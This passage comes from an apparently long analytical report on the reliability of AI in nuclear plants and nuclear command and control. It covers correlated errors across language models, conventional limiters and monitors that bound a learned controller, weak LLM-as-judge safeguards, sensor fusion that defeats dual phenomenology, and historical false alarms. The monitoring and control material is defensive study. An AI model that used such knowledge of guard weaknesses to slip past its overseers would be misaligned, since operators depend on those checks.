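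This sensitivity to wording greatly limits what such studies can contribute to certification. A result applies to the prompts the researchers used, and officers in a real crisis would write different ones. The reliability formula requires tests drawn at random from the conditions of use, but nobody has a collection of real nuclear crises to draw from. Most questions in these studies also have no agreed right answer, so a reviewer can't count failures.

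The stakes are also artificial, which affects the test more than the model, since the model has nothing to lose in a simulation or a real crisis. Each scenario is a tidy paragraph with a few options, whereas a real crisis would involve contradictory reports and phone calls from allies. When the team let models reject the listed options in a small sample, the models did so in 12 of 64 escalation answers. The benchmark lacks a human baseline, which would help put the results in context, although officers in a simulation would also know that nobody will die.

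The studies are therefore more useful for rejecting a system than for approving one. If reordering the options changes a model's recommendation from a nuclear threat to no nuclear option, a buyer has good reason to reject it as an adviser, even without knowing which answer was better. Consistent answers would be much weaker grounds for approving a model. Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

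## Independent layers of protection and shared failures

If neither tests nor data can show that a component is reliable enough, engineers may still be able to use it, provided other equipment keeps the plant safe when it fails. Nuclear plants have always treated pumps, sensors and operators this way. The approach works only if the component and its backup rarely fail together, which is hard to show when both were trained on similar data.

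### Redundancy, diversity and defence in depth

Suppose four identical sensors measure the pressure in a reactor, and the protection system shuts the reactor down if any two of them give a high reading. The plant has more sensors than it needs, which is called redundancy, so one broken sensor can't prevent a shutdown or cause one. Engineers also run the sensors' cables through separate rooms so that a single fire can't destroy them all.

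Now suppose a technician has calibrated all four sensors with the same faulty gauge, so they all read too low. The International Atomic Energy Agency defines such common-cause failures as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". Diversity, which means doing the same job in a different way, would help. For example, a second shutdown system could respond to temperature and have its own maintenance team. Adding a fifth sensor wouldn't help, because the technician would have calibrated it with the same gauge.

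Defence in depth means having several layers of protection that do different jobs. The control system is meant to keep the pressure normal. If that system fails, the protection system shuts down the reactor. If the fuel is still in danger, emergency cooling protects it, and a containment building is designed to hold any radioactive material that escapes. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC say the aim is never to rely on one layer alone, however robust, and they expect the same principle to apply to AI.

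Even diverse equipment can share a weakness. The Sequoyah plant in Tennessee had some backup feedwater pumps driven by electric motors and others driven by steam turbines, so that losing one source of power would not stop them all. In 1998 the packing that seals the pump shafts failed in both kinds. The NRC cites this case in its handbook for risk analysts, and also notes there that equipment from different manufacturers may have the same design. The same caution applies when a buyer compares AI models from rival companies.

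### The beta factor

The beta-factor model is a simple way to calculate how much protection shared failures take away. Suppose a plant has two shutdown channels, either of which can stop the reactor, and each fails with probability q when needed. A fraction β of those failures has a cause that disables both channels, and the rest are independent. The probability that both fail is then:

((1 − β)q)² + βq

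The first term covers two separate failures that coincide by chance, and the second covers both channels failing from a single shared cause. If each channel fails once in 1,000 demands and β is 10%, the first term is 0.0009², or less than one in a million. The second is 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000, so almost all the risk of both channels failing comes from shared causes.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | How often both channels fail |
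|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 demands |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

Adding a third channel would barely improve reliability when β is 10%, because the model assumes that a shared cause disables every channel. The NRC uses more detailed models, in which a shared cause may disable only some channels.

Analysts estimate these fractions from experience. The NRC's database contains 341 common-cause failures at American plants between 1989 and 2021. Analysts have no comparable record for machine-learning components, since plants have hardly begun to use them for safety.

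### Copies of the same model

If two channels run the same frozen network on the same readings, they will normally give the same answer. A second copy protects the plant if one computer breaks down, but for errors in the network itself, β (the fraction of failures that the channels share) is 1. Giving each copy its own sensors would help a little, because slightly different readings could produce different answers in borderline cases. But if the training data contained no examples of a fault, both copies would have the same weakness. Conventional software has the same problem, which is why Sizewell B's second shutdown system could not share the first one's program.

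The three regulators also warn of common-cause failures when several reactors use the same AI system. The NRC's usual figures could understate this risk. Only about 10% of the failures in its database involved similar components in different reactor units, so it tells analysts to multiply their estimates of shared failure between units by 0.1 until it has better data. That discount is reasonable for diesel generators, which wear out separately even if they are the same make, but it would make little sense for an AI system that a supplier copies exactly to every unit, since one bad update could affect them all on the same day.

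The NRC's standard models also leave out shared failures between different systems in the same unit, which the agency admits can understate risk. If a plant used one AI model to plan maintenance for both its cooling pumps and its diesel generators, the NRC's calculations would not include the chance that a single error by the AI causes both to fail.

### Different models with similar errors

A plant could buy its models from two companies instead of one. There is now a fair amount of evidence on how much this helps, but it comes from language models answering questions, not from reactor equipment.

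Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong answer at random. In a larger group of 349 models, on questions that mostly had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

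Kim and colleagues also found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. A plant would have gained almost no diversity by buying both.

Similarly, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together perfectly. At that correlation, averaging the forecasts of three equally good forecasters reduces the typical squared error by only about 15%. If their errors were independent, it would fall by two-thirds. The paper takes its usual range for human forecasters, 0.1 to 0.3, from earlier research. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event that surprises everyone makes all their forecasts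 wrong in the same direction.

The models' confidence does not reliably reveal shared errors either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and several versions of Claude answered 46 difficult science questions and were highly confident in many of the wrong answers they shared. The sample was small, and part of the result was not statistically significant.

Flawed questions account for some of the agreement between models. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) identifies 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in the study got wrong. Some of these questions were faulty, so the models' agreement on them was not evidence of a shared mistake. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, so even two people who had never met would agree on them more often than by chance.

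None of these figures is a value for β. Kim and colleagues' 60%, for instance, counts only questions that both models got wrong, whereas β depends on how often one model fails when the other does. A plant would have to measure β on its own equipment. Suppose it tests two fault detectors on 1,000 real faults and each misses 20. If their errors were independent, they would share fewer than one miss on average. If they share 12, β is about 60%, and the pair is not much better than either detector alone. Better detectors make fewer errors to compare, so β is hardest to measure for the equipment that most needs a low β.

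Using different kinds of data is probably a better way to reduce β than using different suppliers. A network that monitors a pump's vibration and another that monitors its temperature can miss different faults, at least when a fault affects only one of those signals. The evidence doesn't show that two learned components are useless together, but plant operators can't assume they fail independently just because they have different names.

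### A learned component behind a simple guard

The three regulators favour a different kind of diversity, in which a much simpler system stands between the AI and the plant. They suggest using conventional equipment to limit the AI's inputs and outputs, so that trust can rest on the whole arrangement rather than on the AI. If every output within those limits is safe, it matters much less why the AI made a bad choice.

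Suppose a learned model controls the valve that lets water into a nuclear plant's steam generator. In many plants, water from the reactor heats a separate supply of water in the steam generator, and the steam drives the turbine. If the water level in the steam generator falls too far, the reactor loses its normal means of removing heat.

1. The model reads the water level, the steam flow and the reactor's power, and proposes opening the valve from 60% to 75%.
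2. A conventional limiter applies two written rules. At this power, the valve must stay between 50% and 70% open, and it can't move by more than 2 percentage points a second. The valve therefore opens to 70%, which takes five seconds.
3. A monitor checks the water level, which should be about 50%. If the level goes below 45% or above 55%, or if the model stops responding, the monitor disconnects the model and an ordinary controller takes over the valve.
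4. If the level still falls to 25%, the protection system shuts down the reactor and starts backup pumps. It has its own sensors and doesn't depend on any of the other equipment.

To check the design, an engineer assumes that the model does the worst thing the limiter allows. Suppose it holds the valve at 50% when the plant needs much more water, and the level drops by half a percentage point a second. After the monitor reacts at 45%, the level would take another 40 seconds to reach 25%. If the ordinary controller needs 15 seconds to stop the fall, it should succeed in time. The engineer can confirm this with physics and ordinary tests, without predicting what the network will do. The check has to cover sequences of commands as well as single ones, because the model could do damage by swinging the valve back and forth within its limits.

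Layers that share a sensor can also fail together. If the model, the monitor and the ordinary controller all read the same level sensor and it sticks at 50%, none of them will react as the water drains away. Only the protection system, with its separate sensors, would stop the accident.

The model still has to be reasonably good. Suppose the monitor and the ordinary controller fail together once in every 10,000 times they have to take over from the model. If they have to take over once a week, they will fail about once in 190 years, leaving only the protection system. At once a decade, they will fail about once in 100,000 years. Adelard makes a related point about a learned component that can trip the reactor, with a conventional system as backup. The backup covers missed trips, but every false trip still causes an outage, so the plant needs some assurance about the AI as well.

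The regulators also see advantages in modular design, which divides an AI system into smaller parts, each with one well-defined function. Engineers can then trace a fault to one module and keep it from affecting the others, which is much harder with a single large model that controls everything. Modules also give engineers more places to set limits. They aren't necessarily independent, though, since two modules trained on the same faulty sensor records could both be wrong.

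### When no simple guard exists

The water-level example is favourable to AI because a dangerous level is easy to define. Many proposed uses have no such clear limit. Suppose a model estimates the thickness of a corroded pipe from inspection data, and the pipe needs to be at least 6 mm thick. A limiter could reject an estimate of 90 mm as absurd. But if the pipe is really 5 mm thick and the model estimates 7 mm, the limiter would accept the estimate because it is plausible. To catch that error, the limiter would need a separate measurement of the pipe.

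Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. A model could propose where to put each fuel assembly at the next refuelling, choosing from more arrangements than anyone could try. An established physics program could then calculate whether the arrangement would overheat any of the fuel. The engineers wouldn't need to trust the model, because a poor proposal would fail the check and they would lose only time.

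By contrast, if an AI adviser concludes that one of four steam generators is leaking, the only way to check the diagnosis is to repeat it from the same readings. A guard that could do this would be about as complicated as the adviser, and a plant with such a guard might not need the adviser.

Adelard considers using a second, simpler model as the guard when conventional equipment can't do the job. A deep neural network would make the decisions, and a decision tree or a set of rules that people can understand could veto them. Adelard would allow this where the consequences of failure are low enough, for instance because the system has a safe state to fall back on. However, a simple model may miss subtle mistakes, and if it vetoes everything unfamiliar, it will also block the good decisions that justified using the network. Adelard acknowledges that restrictions could become so strict that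 AI loses its advantage over conventional equipment. It lists how much risk guards and monitors can remove as a subject for further research.

Using one language model to check another looks even less promising. When Kim and colleagues had models judge other models' answers, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. Judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves. A model used as a safeguard in this way would let through errors it shared and might block correct answers to questions it would have got wrong.

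The three regulators accept that in some applications conventional technology can't step in effectively to prevent the consequences of an AI failure, and that in others the consequences may be so serious that using AI would be very hard to justify. The preferred architecture therefore helps only where a simple guard can stop every dangerous output in time. In those cases, the operator doesn't need a precise failure probability for the network. Without such a guard, the operator has to prove that the network itself is reliable.

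### Missile warning and the fusion of sensors

Missile warning systems use different types of sensor to guard against false signals. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, define dual phenomenology as the principle that at least two types of sensor must confirm a nuclear attack before a country responds. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket, and ground radars bounce radio waves off the missile. Solar glare might register as a launch on the satellite, but it wouldn't produce a radar echo. According to Saltini and colleagues, the American system issues an alert only if at least two independent sensor systems have detected a potential threat.

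A 2011 Strategic Command instruction shows how dual phenomenology differs from redundancy. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes a partly redacted copy of the instruction, which later orders may have replaced. The instruction calls for "stereo" coverage in some areas, in which two infrared satellites view the same missile from different angles. This helps to locate the missile, but both satellites still depend on heat. The instruction bases dual phenomenology on infrared and radar coverage together. Reports travel by a fast route and a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack, and software deletes the second copy when it arrives so that the same evidence isn't counted twice.

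The American system already has some shared weak points. The same satellites and ground stations serve strategic warning, which has to be nearly free of errors, and theatre warning, which alerts forces in a region to shorter-range missiles. Theatre commanders have only minutes to react, so they accept more false reports in return for faster warning. Hayes observes that a fault in the shared equipment could affect both kinds of warning. A fault in a learned component of the shared processing could do the same, particularly if its developers had tuned it for the speed that theatre commanders want.

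AI could remove much of the remaining independence by combining the sensors' data into a single assessment. Saltini and colleagues expect the United States to use AI to combine data this way, to reduce false alarms and confirm threats faster, although they infer this partly from official statements and priorities. Suppose a trained model gives 8 points to a strong infrared signal, subtracts 2 because the radar detects nothing, and reports an attack at 5 points or more. The total is 6, so it reports an attack based on one sensor. The developers may still have trained it correctly if nearly every strong infrared signal in their data came from a real launch. But under dual phenomenology, the attack would not have been confirmed, because the radar detected nothing.

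An officer who sees only "attack, 97% confidence" can't tell that the radar contributed nothing. If the officer treats this output as confirming the satellite's alarm, the same infrared signal has been counted twice. The model is also a shared point of failure, because a mistake in its training or a bad update would affect how it interprets both satellite and radar data.

Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, see this danger in China's plans. China has built infrared satellites and large radars, so it could require confirmation from both. But researchers connected with its military have published several designs that fuse data from many sensors to recognise missiles faster, and some Chinese experts see AI as a way to reduce false alarms without slowing a counterstrike. Richter and Tom conclude from published research that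 China probably lacks a dual-phenomenology safeguard, but they acknowledge that they can't be highly confident because the rules are secret.

As Richter and Tom recognise, fusion can reduce the effect of noise in any one sensor and keep working if a sensor fails. American command centres also compared satellite and radar reports long before anyone proposed using machine learning for it. The safeguard depends on whether the requirement for two confirmations remains outside the model. One program could assess only infrared data and another only radar data, and a written rule could withhold confirmation unless both reported an attack. The fused verdict could still appear on the screen as advice. Richter and Tom would count separate assessments of this kind as a sign that China did have the safeguard, but they found little evidence of them in Chinese journals.

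A rule that requires both types of sensor to confirm an attack is the closest that missile warning comes to the limiter on the water valve, because an engineer can read and test the rule. But the two confirmations may not be independent. If developers trained both programs on the same simulated attacks, a mistake in the simulation could mislead both. The rule also makes missing a real attack more likely. If each type of sensor independently misses 1 missile in 100, the rule will miss about 2 in 100.

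## False alarms and missed attacks in nuclear command and control

Every part of NC3 involves a trade-off between preventing false alarms and detecting real attacks, because commanders have to do both with the same sensors, computers and officers.

### Always and never

Under the American "always/never" requirement, nuclear weapons must always work on a valid order and never work otherwise. These two goals conflict. A longer unlocking code makes it harder for a rogue officer to fire a missile, but it also gives a crew under attack more chances to make a mistake carrying out a valid order.

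Part of the "never" requirement is defined by numerical limits on the risk of accidental detonation. Carl Walske, chairman of the committee that linked the Pentagon with the Atomic Energy Commission, set these limits in 1968, and US warheads still have to meet them. They apply to a warhead that has not received the signals that arm it.

| Situation | Event to avoid | Highest acceptable probability |
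|---|---|---|
| Normal storage, transport and handling | Nuclear detonation | 1 in a billion over the warhead's lifetime |
| An accident, such as a fire or a plane crash | Nuclear detonation | 1 in a million per accident |
| Something sets off the warhead's conventional explosive at one point | Nuclear yield above that of 4 pounds of TNT | 1 in a million |

If all 3,700 or so American warheads just barely met the limit for normal conditions, the chance that any of them would ever detonate in those conditions would be about 1 in 270,000. Designers make such claims credible partly by including parts that fail early in a fire, before the barriers around the detonators do. This leaves the warhead in a safe state, unable to produce a nuclear explosion.

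These limits don't cover mistaken decisions. If a president believed a false warning and ordered an attack, the warheads could explode as intended and still meet every criterion. There is no comparable public limit on the chance of that happening.

Unlike a reactor, a warning system has no safe state. Switching it off would mean missing every attack, and either believing or dismissing a doubtful signal could lead to catastrophe.

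The closest thing to a safe state is outside the warning system, in forces that could survive an attack, such as submarines at sea. A president who is sure of being able to retaliate later can wait for proof. But Hart and Goldwater (1980), two senators who investigated false alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee, explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* why waiting is unattractive. Missiles from enemy submarines could quickly destroy many of the sensors and command posts on the ground, so commanders would have full use of their system only for a short time.

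### Test data on a live display, 1979

On 9 November 1979, a display in Colorado showed a mass missile attack on the United States. The display belonged to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian command responsible for missile warning. The attack was a test simulation that had somehow reached the live system, which automatically passed the warning to other command centres.

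Officers compared the display with the sensors. According to Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a set of White House and Pentagon memos, the display showed over 200 missiles on their way from submarines, while radars that were working normally detected none. The satellites showed no launches either. Officers noticed such inconsistencies within 60 seconds, and a conference of senior officers judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from when the test data appeared to when NORAD gave its assessment. The two accounts may use different starting points.

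In the meantime, ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency airborne command post, without the president on board. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

Test software had "inexplicably" transferred its simulated attack to the live display, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which publishes declassified documents on these alarms. It calls the enduring newspaper story that someone had loaded the wrong training tape a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that the exact failure could not be reproduced, but the remedy didn't depend on a full explanation. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes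 a separate $16 million test centre that let NORAD stop testing software on the live system.

### A string of 2s, June 1980

The alarms of June 1980 came from equipment that carried NORAD's conclusions to other command posts. To check that the lines were open, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random.

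This timeline for 3 June comes mainly from *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memo from Brown to Carter. Strategic Air Command (SAC) ran the American bombers and land-based missiles at the time.

| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows 2 missiles from submarines, then 200 |
| Under 2 | SAC tells bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines |
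| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles |
| Soon after | It shows 220 land-based missiles, all of which have supposedly already landed |
| 32 | Officers end the conference that was assessing the threat |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

All the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. NORAD's screen showed no missiles because it received its data by another route. This helped expose the error but also made it harder to trace, since NORAD couldn't see what it was sending to everyone else.

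The episode lasted about as long as a Soviet land-based missile would have taken to arrive. The Pentagon's duty officer called the senior conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But convening it triggered standard steps for surviving an attack, and Pacific Command's airborne command post took off.

On 6 June, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missile warnings came back. A software patch from the previous days failed to catch them. SAC's crews started their engines again, and the alert lasted 17 minutes.

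The chip may not explain all the false displays. On 28 May, a six-second false display at the alternate command centre showed 9,000 missiles, and on 6 June the Pentagon's display showed 6. Changing zeros to 2s could not produce either number. Brown also told Carter that NORAD could not reproduce the suspected circuit's failure in tests, according to the National Security Archive. After a later analysis, a contractor still blamed the chip, which was probably at least the main cause.

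The best-known story about these alarms probably also dates from June. Robert Gates, a former White House staff member, wrote in his memoir that a call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles. A second call reported 2,200, and a third revealed the error one minute before Brzezinski planned to telephone the president. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, but the hour better fits 3 June, when the first false missiles appeared at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington. The numbers also resemble those on the June displays.

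NORAD changed the format of its line checks and installed a screen that showed its outgoing warnings. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with data from the sensors before alerting crews. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Brzezinski told Carter that a permanent secure telephone link would help the centres override false computer warnings. These were sensible repairs, but GAO found in 1985 that false events had not stopped.

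Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war, because people had correctly recognized the machines' errors. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, was less confident. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that the same faults could have led to worse decisions if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis.

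### Five missiles, 1983

The Soviet alarm of 1983 began with the sensors. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, at a time of high tension with the West, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). A computer that analysed satellite data reported one American missile launch, then four more. The usual explanation is that a satellite's sensors detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which resembled the heat of rocket engines. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* page calls it the "autumn equinox incident" because the angle of the sun mattered.

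The public record of Petrov's alarm is thinner than for the American alarms and relies heavily on what he said later, so there is no official minute-by-minute timeline to compare with Brown's. Physics Today gives three reasons he judged the alarm to be false. He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. He distrusted the satellite system, which was new. The ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing.

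Radar was the strongest of these checks, but it couldn't help in the first few minutes. His expectation of a large attack was reasonable at the time, though it would have led him to dismiss a real attack with a few missiles. The equipment may have had a similar weakness. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, judged that the later Russian system could detect a massive attack but was less dependable for smaller ones. If officers expect a massive attack and sensors are less dependable at detecting anything smaller, both could miss a small attack.

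It is also unclear how much depended on Petrov. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) reports that Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, doubts that Petrov alone prevented a strike. Other people and procedures stood between an alarm in his bunker and an order to launch.

### How likely is it that an alarm is real?

Petrov and the American officers had to judge how likely an attack was after an alarm. That depends on the prior as well as on the alarm, and Bayes' rule combines the two:

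chance of attack after an alarm = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Here p is the chance of an attack on a given day before any alarm (the prior), d is the chance that the system detects a real attack, and f is the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack.

Suppose a warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives one false alarm every 10,000 days, or about 27 years, and that the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million. All three figures are invented, and nobody knows the real chance of an attack. Over a billion such days, the system would detect 990 of 1,000 attacks and give about 100,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

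| Chance of attack that day | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 days | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million days | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 (a crisis) | 1 in 10,000 days | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 (a crisis) | 1 in a million days | 99.9% |

On an ordinary day, an alarm would be false 99 times out of 100 even if the detector missed almost no attacks and gave a false alarm only once in a generation. If false alarms were a hundred times rarer, the chance that an alarm was real would still be only 50%. Historically, false alarms were much more frequent than with this hypothetical detector. Hart and Goldwater list four threat assessment conferences, which brought in senior officers, between January 1979 and June 1980, and none involved an attack. At that rate, about one every 137 days, and with the same detection rate and prior probability of a peacetime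 attack, the chance that such an alert was real would be about 1 in 7,000.

Nearly all peacetime alarms are false, so officers could get used to dismissing them and miss a real attack even if the sensors work perfectly. After the November 1979 incident, the State Department adviser Marshal Shulman complained of a "complacency" about false alerts. Brown told Carter in the Department of Defense memo that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead people to ignore a real one.

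In a crisis, leaders may raise their estimate of the chance that the same detector's alarm is real from 1% to 91%. The entire increase comes from their belief that an attack is more likely. If they put the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 100,000, they will be 91% certain that the alarm is real when the true figure is 9%.

The false-alarm rate is also unlikely to stay the same in a crisis, when the other side may move its missiles, jam sensors or hold exercises, and crews may be running equipment in unfamiliar ways. If false alarms became ten times as frequent, the 91% chance that an alarm is real would fall to about 50%. Even at 91%, a policy of launching on every such alarm would start a nuclear war by mistake about one time in 11.

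The good judgement officers showed during the 1979 false alarm offers little comfort. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* observes that low tension made them sceptical from the start. Relations with Moscow were not warm, but nobody expected a missile attack that day. A leader is most likely to rely on attack warnings in a crisis, when that scepticism would be weakest.

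A second, independent sensor can greatly change the estimated chance of an attack. Suppose a satellite alarm in the crisis example puts that chance at 91%. If a radar that would detect 99% of real attacks then detects nothing, the chance falls to about 9%. The officers' comparisons with the sensors and dual phenomenology are both based on this arithmetic. But the lack of a radar detection is evidence against an attack only once the missiles should be in the radar's view, so the check takes time.

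### Better discrimination and more time

General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told an intelligence conference in October 2024 that AI would improve decision-making by informing commanders faster and more efficiently, but that people must still make the decisions. His successor, Admiral Correll, has also praised AI's speed. Some Chinese experts hope that AI will reduce false alarms.

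The case for better ways to tell missile launches from other signals is quite strong. The satellites had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch without overwhelming people with irrelevant signals, and Hart and Goldwater described finding that balance as "a continuing problem". Raising a fixed threshold reduces false alarms but misses more launches. A classifier that used a signal's brightness, shape and movement together could reduce both errors, because it might separate rocket engines from reflected sunlight more accurately than a fixed threshold does.

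AI could also give leaders more time. If software confirms or dismisses a signal in one minute instead of four, the president gains three minutes, which could double the time to decide from three minutes to six. It might also reveal a contradiction between two command posts that busy officers had missed. In June 1980, a simple program without machine learning could have detected that SAC and the Pentagon were receiving warnings of different attacks.

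A learned classifier might have prevented the 1983 false alarm if its training data had included similar reflections, but the satellite system was new, so its developers might have had few examples. The June 1980 fault was downstream of NORAD's analysis, so better analysis of the sensors' signals would have made no difference. The false attack in 1979 was a simulation designed to look real. A classifier given only those data could well have reported an attack with high confidence, perhaps more readily than an officer would have, because simulated attacks would have made up much of its training data.

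### Spoofing, surprises and speed

In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation report experts' fears that militaries will use AI before it is ready, or that enemies will subvert it. An enemy who knew which features a classifier relied on might disguise a missile launch as a satellite launch. An enemy or a third country might also imitate an attack. The worry predates machine learning. Hart and Goldwater asked whether officers could have handled a real attack if somebody had introduced false data just before it.

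Unfamiliar inputs can cause the same problem even when no enemy is involved. A classifier trained to distinguish missile launches, satellite launches and clouds has no suitable category for an exploding gas pipeline. Unless its developers have built in a way to report an unknown event, it will spread its confidence across those three categories and may strongly favour one of them. A war would produce many such unfamiliar events.

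A confidence score can mislead even if the classifier is working well. Suppose developers train it on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events, and it gives a new signal a 98% chance of being an attack. That figure is right only if attacks and harmless events are equally common, and it means that an attack is 49 times as likely as a harmless event to produce this signal. If only one in a million of the signals the system receives comes from an attack, the chance that this one does is about 1 in 20,000. An officer who sees "98%" can't be expected to make this correction in a few minutes, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, makes the error more likely. Developers can adjust the score for a realistic prior probability of attack, but they have to choose one, and the right value changes in a crisis.

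Faster analysis may also speed up a confrontation instead of giving leaders more time to think, a risk that Correll himself sees in adversaries' AI. In 1980, the Soviet Union could have noticed SAC's alerts and raised its own, which SAC would then have detected. According to the National Security Archive, an unnamed US defence official would not rule out such a "chain reaction" when journalists asked about it. Officers stopped the American alerts within minutes. They might have less chance to do so if software on both sides recommended each step within seconds.

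Improved discrimination is still worth having because it reduces false alarms in both calm and crisis, but it is dangerous to treat it as a reason to act sooner. In the crisis example, the better detector's alarm is real 99.9% of the time only if its false-alarm rate stays at one in a million days during a crisis, for which its developers had no data. Its operators would need about 8,000 years without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate was that low. It is safer to use the classifier to flag doubtful warnings or prioritise warnings, while keeping the sensors' separate reports and the time officers need to compare them.

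### Predicting a launch

Some military planners want software to give warning before a missile leaves the ground. Preparations for a launch can leave traces, such as trucks moving out of a garrison, fuel deliveries and changes in radio traffic. A model could combine satellite images with intercepted signals to estimate whether a launch is likely. Reuters reported in 2018 that the US military was funding research that aimed to do this and to track mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere (*Deep in the Pentagon, a secret AI program to find hidden nuclear missiles*). A government warned of a likely launch might issue a threat, alert its defences, disrupt the launch electronically or bomb the launcher.

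A 1990 review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, released in 2015, described a KGB computer model from the Cold War that compared Soviet and American strength to judge whether the United States might be tempted to attack. The model gave the United States a score of 100, and Soviet officials considered a Soviet score of 60 safe. By 1984 the Soviet score had reportedly fallen to 45. The model had no data on American intentions, and the falling score may have added to Soviet leaders' fear of an attack that the United States was not planning.

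Predicting a launch is harder than detecting one because most activity that looks like launch preparation is an exercise. If one in 1,000 deployments of missile trucks is preparation for an attack and the rest are exercises, a model that flags 99% of the attack preparations and 1% of the exercises would be correct in about 9% of its warnings. Radar couldn't confirm a warning because no missile would be in flight yet, and even if the other side was preparing to attack, its leaders might still call it off. A government that bombed the launchers to prevent an attack could start a war that would otherwise not have happened.

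Even a model that its owner never acts on could frighten an opponent. Many countries rely on mobile missiles because an enemy can't destroy launchers it can't find. If a country has 100 launchers and its enemy can find and destroy half, 50 remain for retaliation. If software raises the share to 95%, only five remain, and missile defences might stop the missiles they fire. Geist and Lohn make this argument about AI and mobile launchers, and add that a capability can be destabilising even if it works poorly, as long as the other side fears that it might work well.

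The threat is uncertain, because decoys, tunnels and frequent movement can defeat surveillance, and submarines are even harder to find. Prediction might also sometimes calm a crisis by showing that the other side is not preparing to launch. But the country under surveillance can't tell how well the model works or how its owner intends to use it. That country may protect its missiles by scattering them early, giving local commanders more authority to fire, or planning to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack.

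Launching on warning makes a false alarm much more dangerous. *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (Podvig, 2006) links this danger to Russia's fear of losing its missiles in a first strike. It argues that cutting the forces on high alert to about 500 warheads on each side would not reduce the risk of an accidental launch, because Russia's forces would remain about as vulnerable as before. If this is right, better American software for finding Russian launchers could make a Russian false alarm more likely to end in a launch, even if neither side's warning systems changed.

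## Human control and reliance on machine advice

During the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers noticed within minutes that a machine was wrong. Governments that promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons are relying on people to catch such errors again. But "human control" can mean that a human gives the final order, can check the advice behind it, or would detect an error in time, and a person who gives the final order may be unable to do the other two.

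### An order that nobody could check

Suppose a country's warning software combines the data from all its sensors into a one-page assessment for the president. One night the assessment wrongly reports 40 incoming missiles, the first due to land in 15 minutes. The president reads the page and asks the senior officer on duty whether he agrees. He does, and she orders retaliation with a code that only she holds.

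A human gave that order, and no missile could have launched without it. But the officer had read only the page the president read, so the officer's agreement added no evidence. The software had discarded the readings it scored as irrelevant, and its engineers would have needed two hours to work out how it reached its conclusion.

Now suppose the software keeps all the readings, and a trained officer could find the error in two minutes by comparing them with the assessment. He has made this comparison hundreds of times in four years without finding a mistake, so tonight he only glances at the second screen, sees a few signals that might be missiles, and confirms the attack without detecting the error.

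Codes and locks can ensure that a human gives the order. Designers can make it possible to check the machine's advice by keeping the data and leaving enough time. Whether people would catch an error depends on how they behave, so the evidence has to come from watching them, preferably in exercises with planted errors.

### What governments have promised

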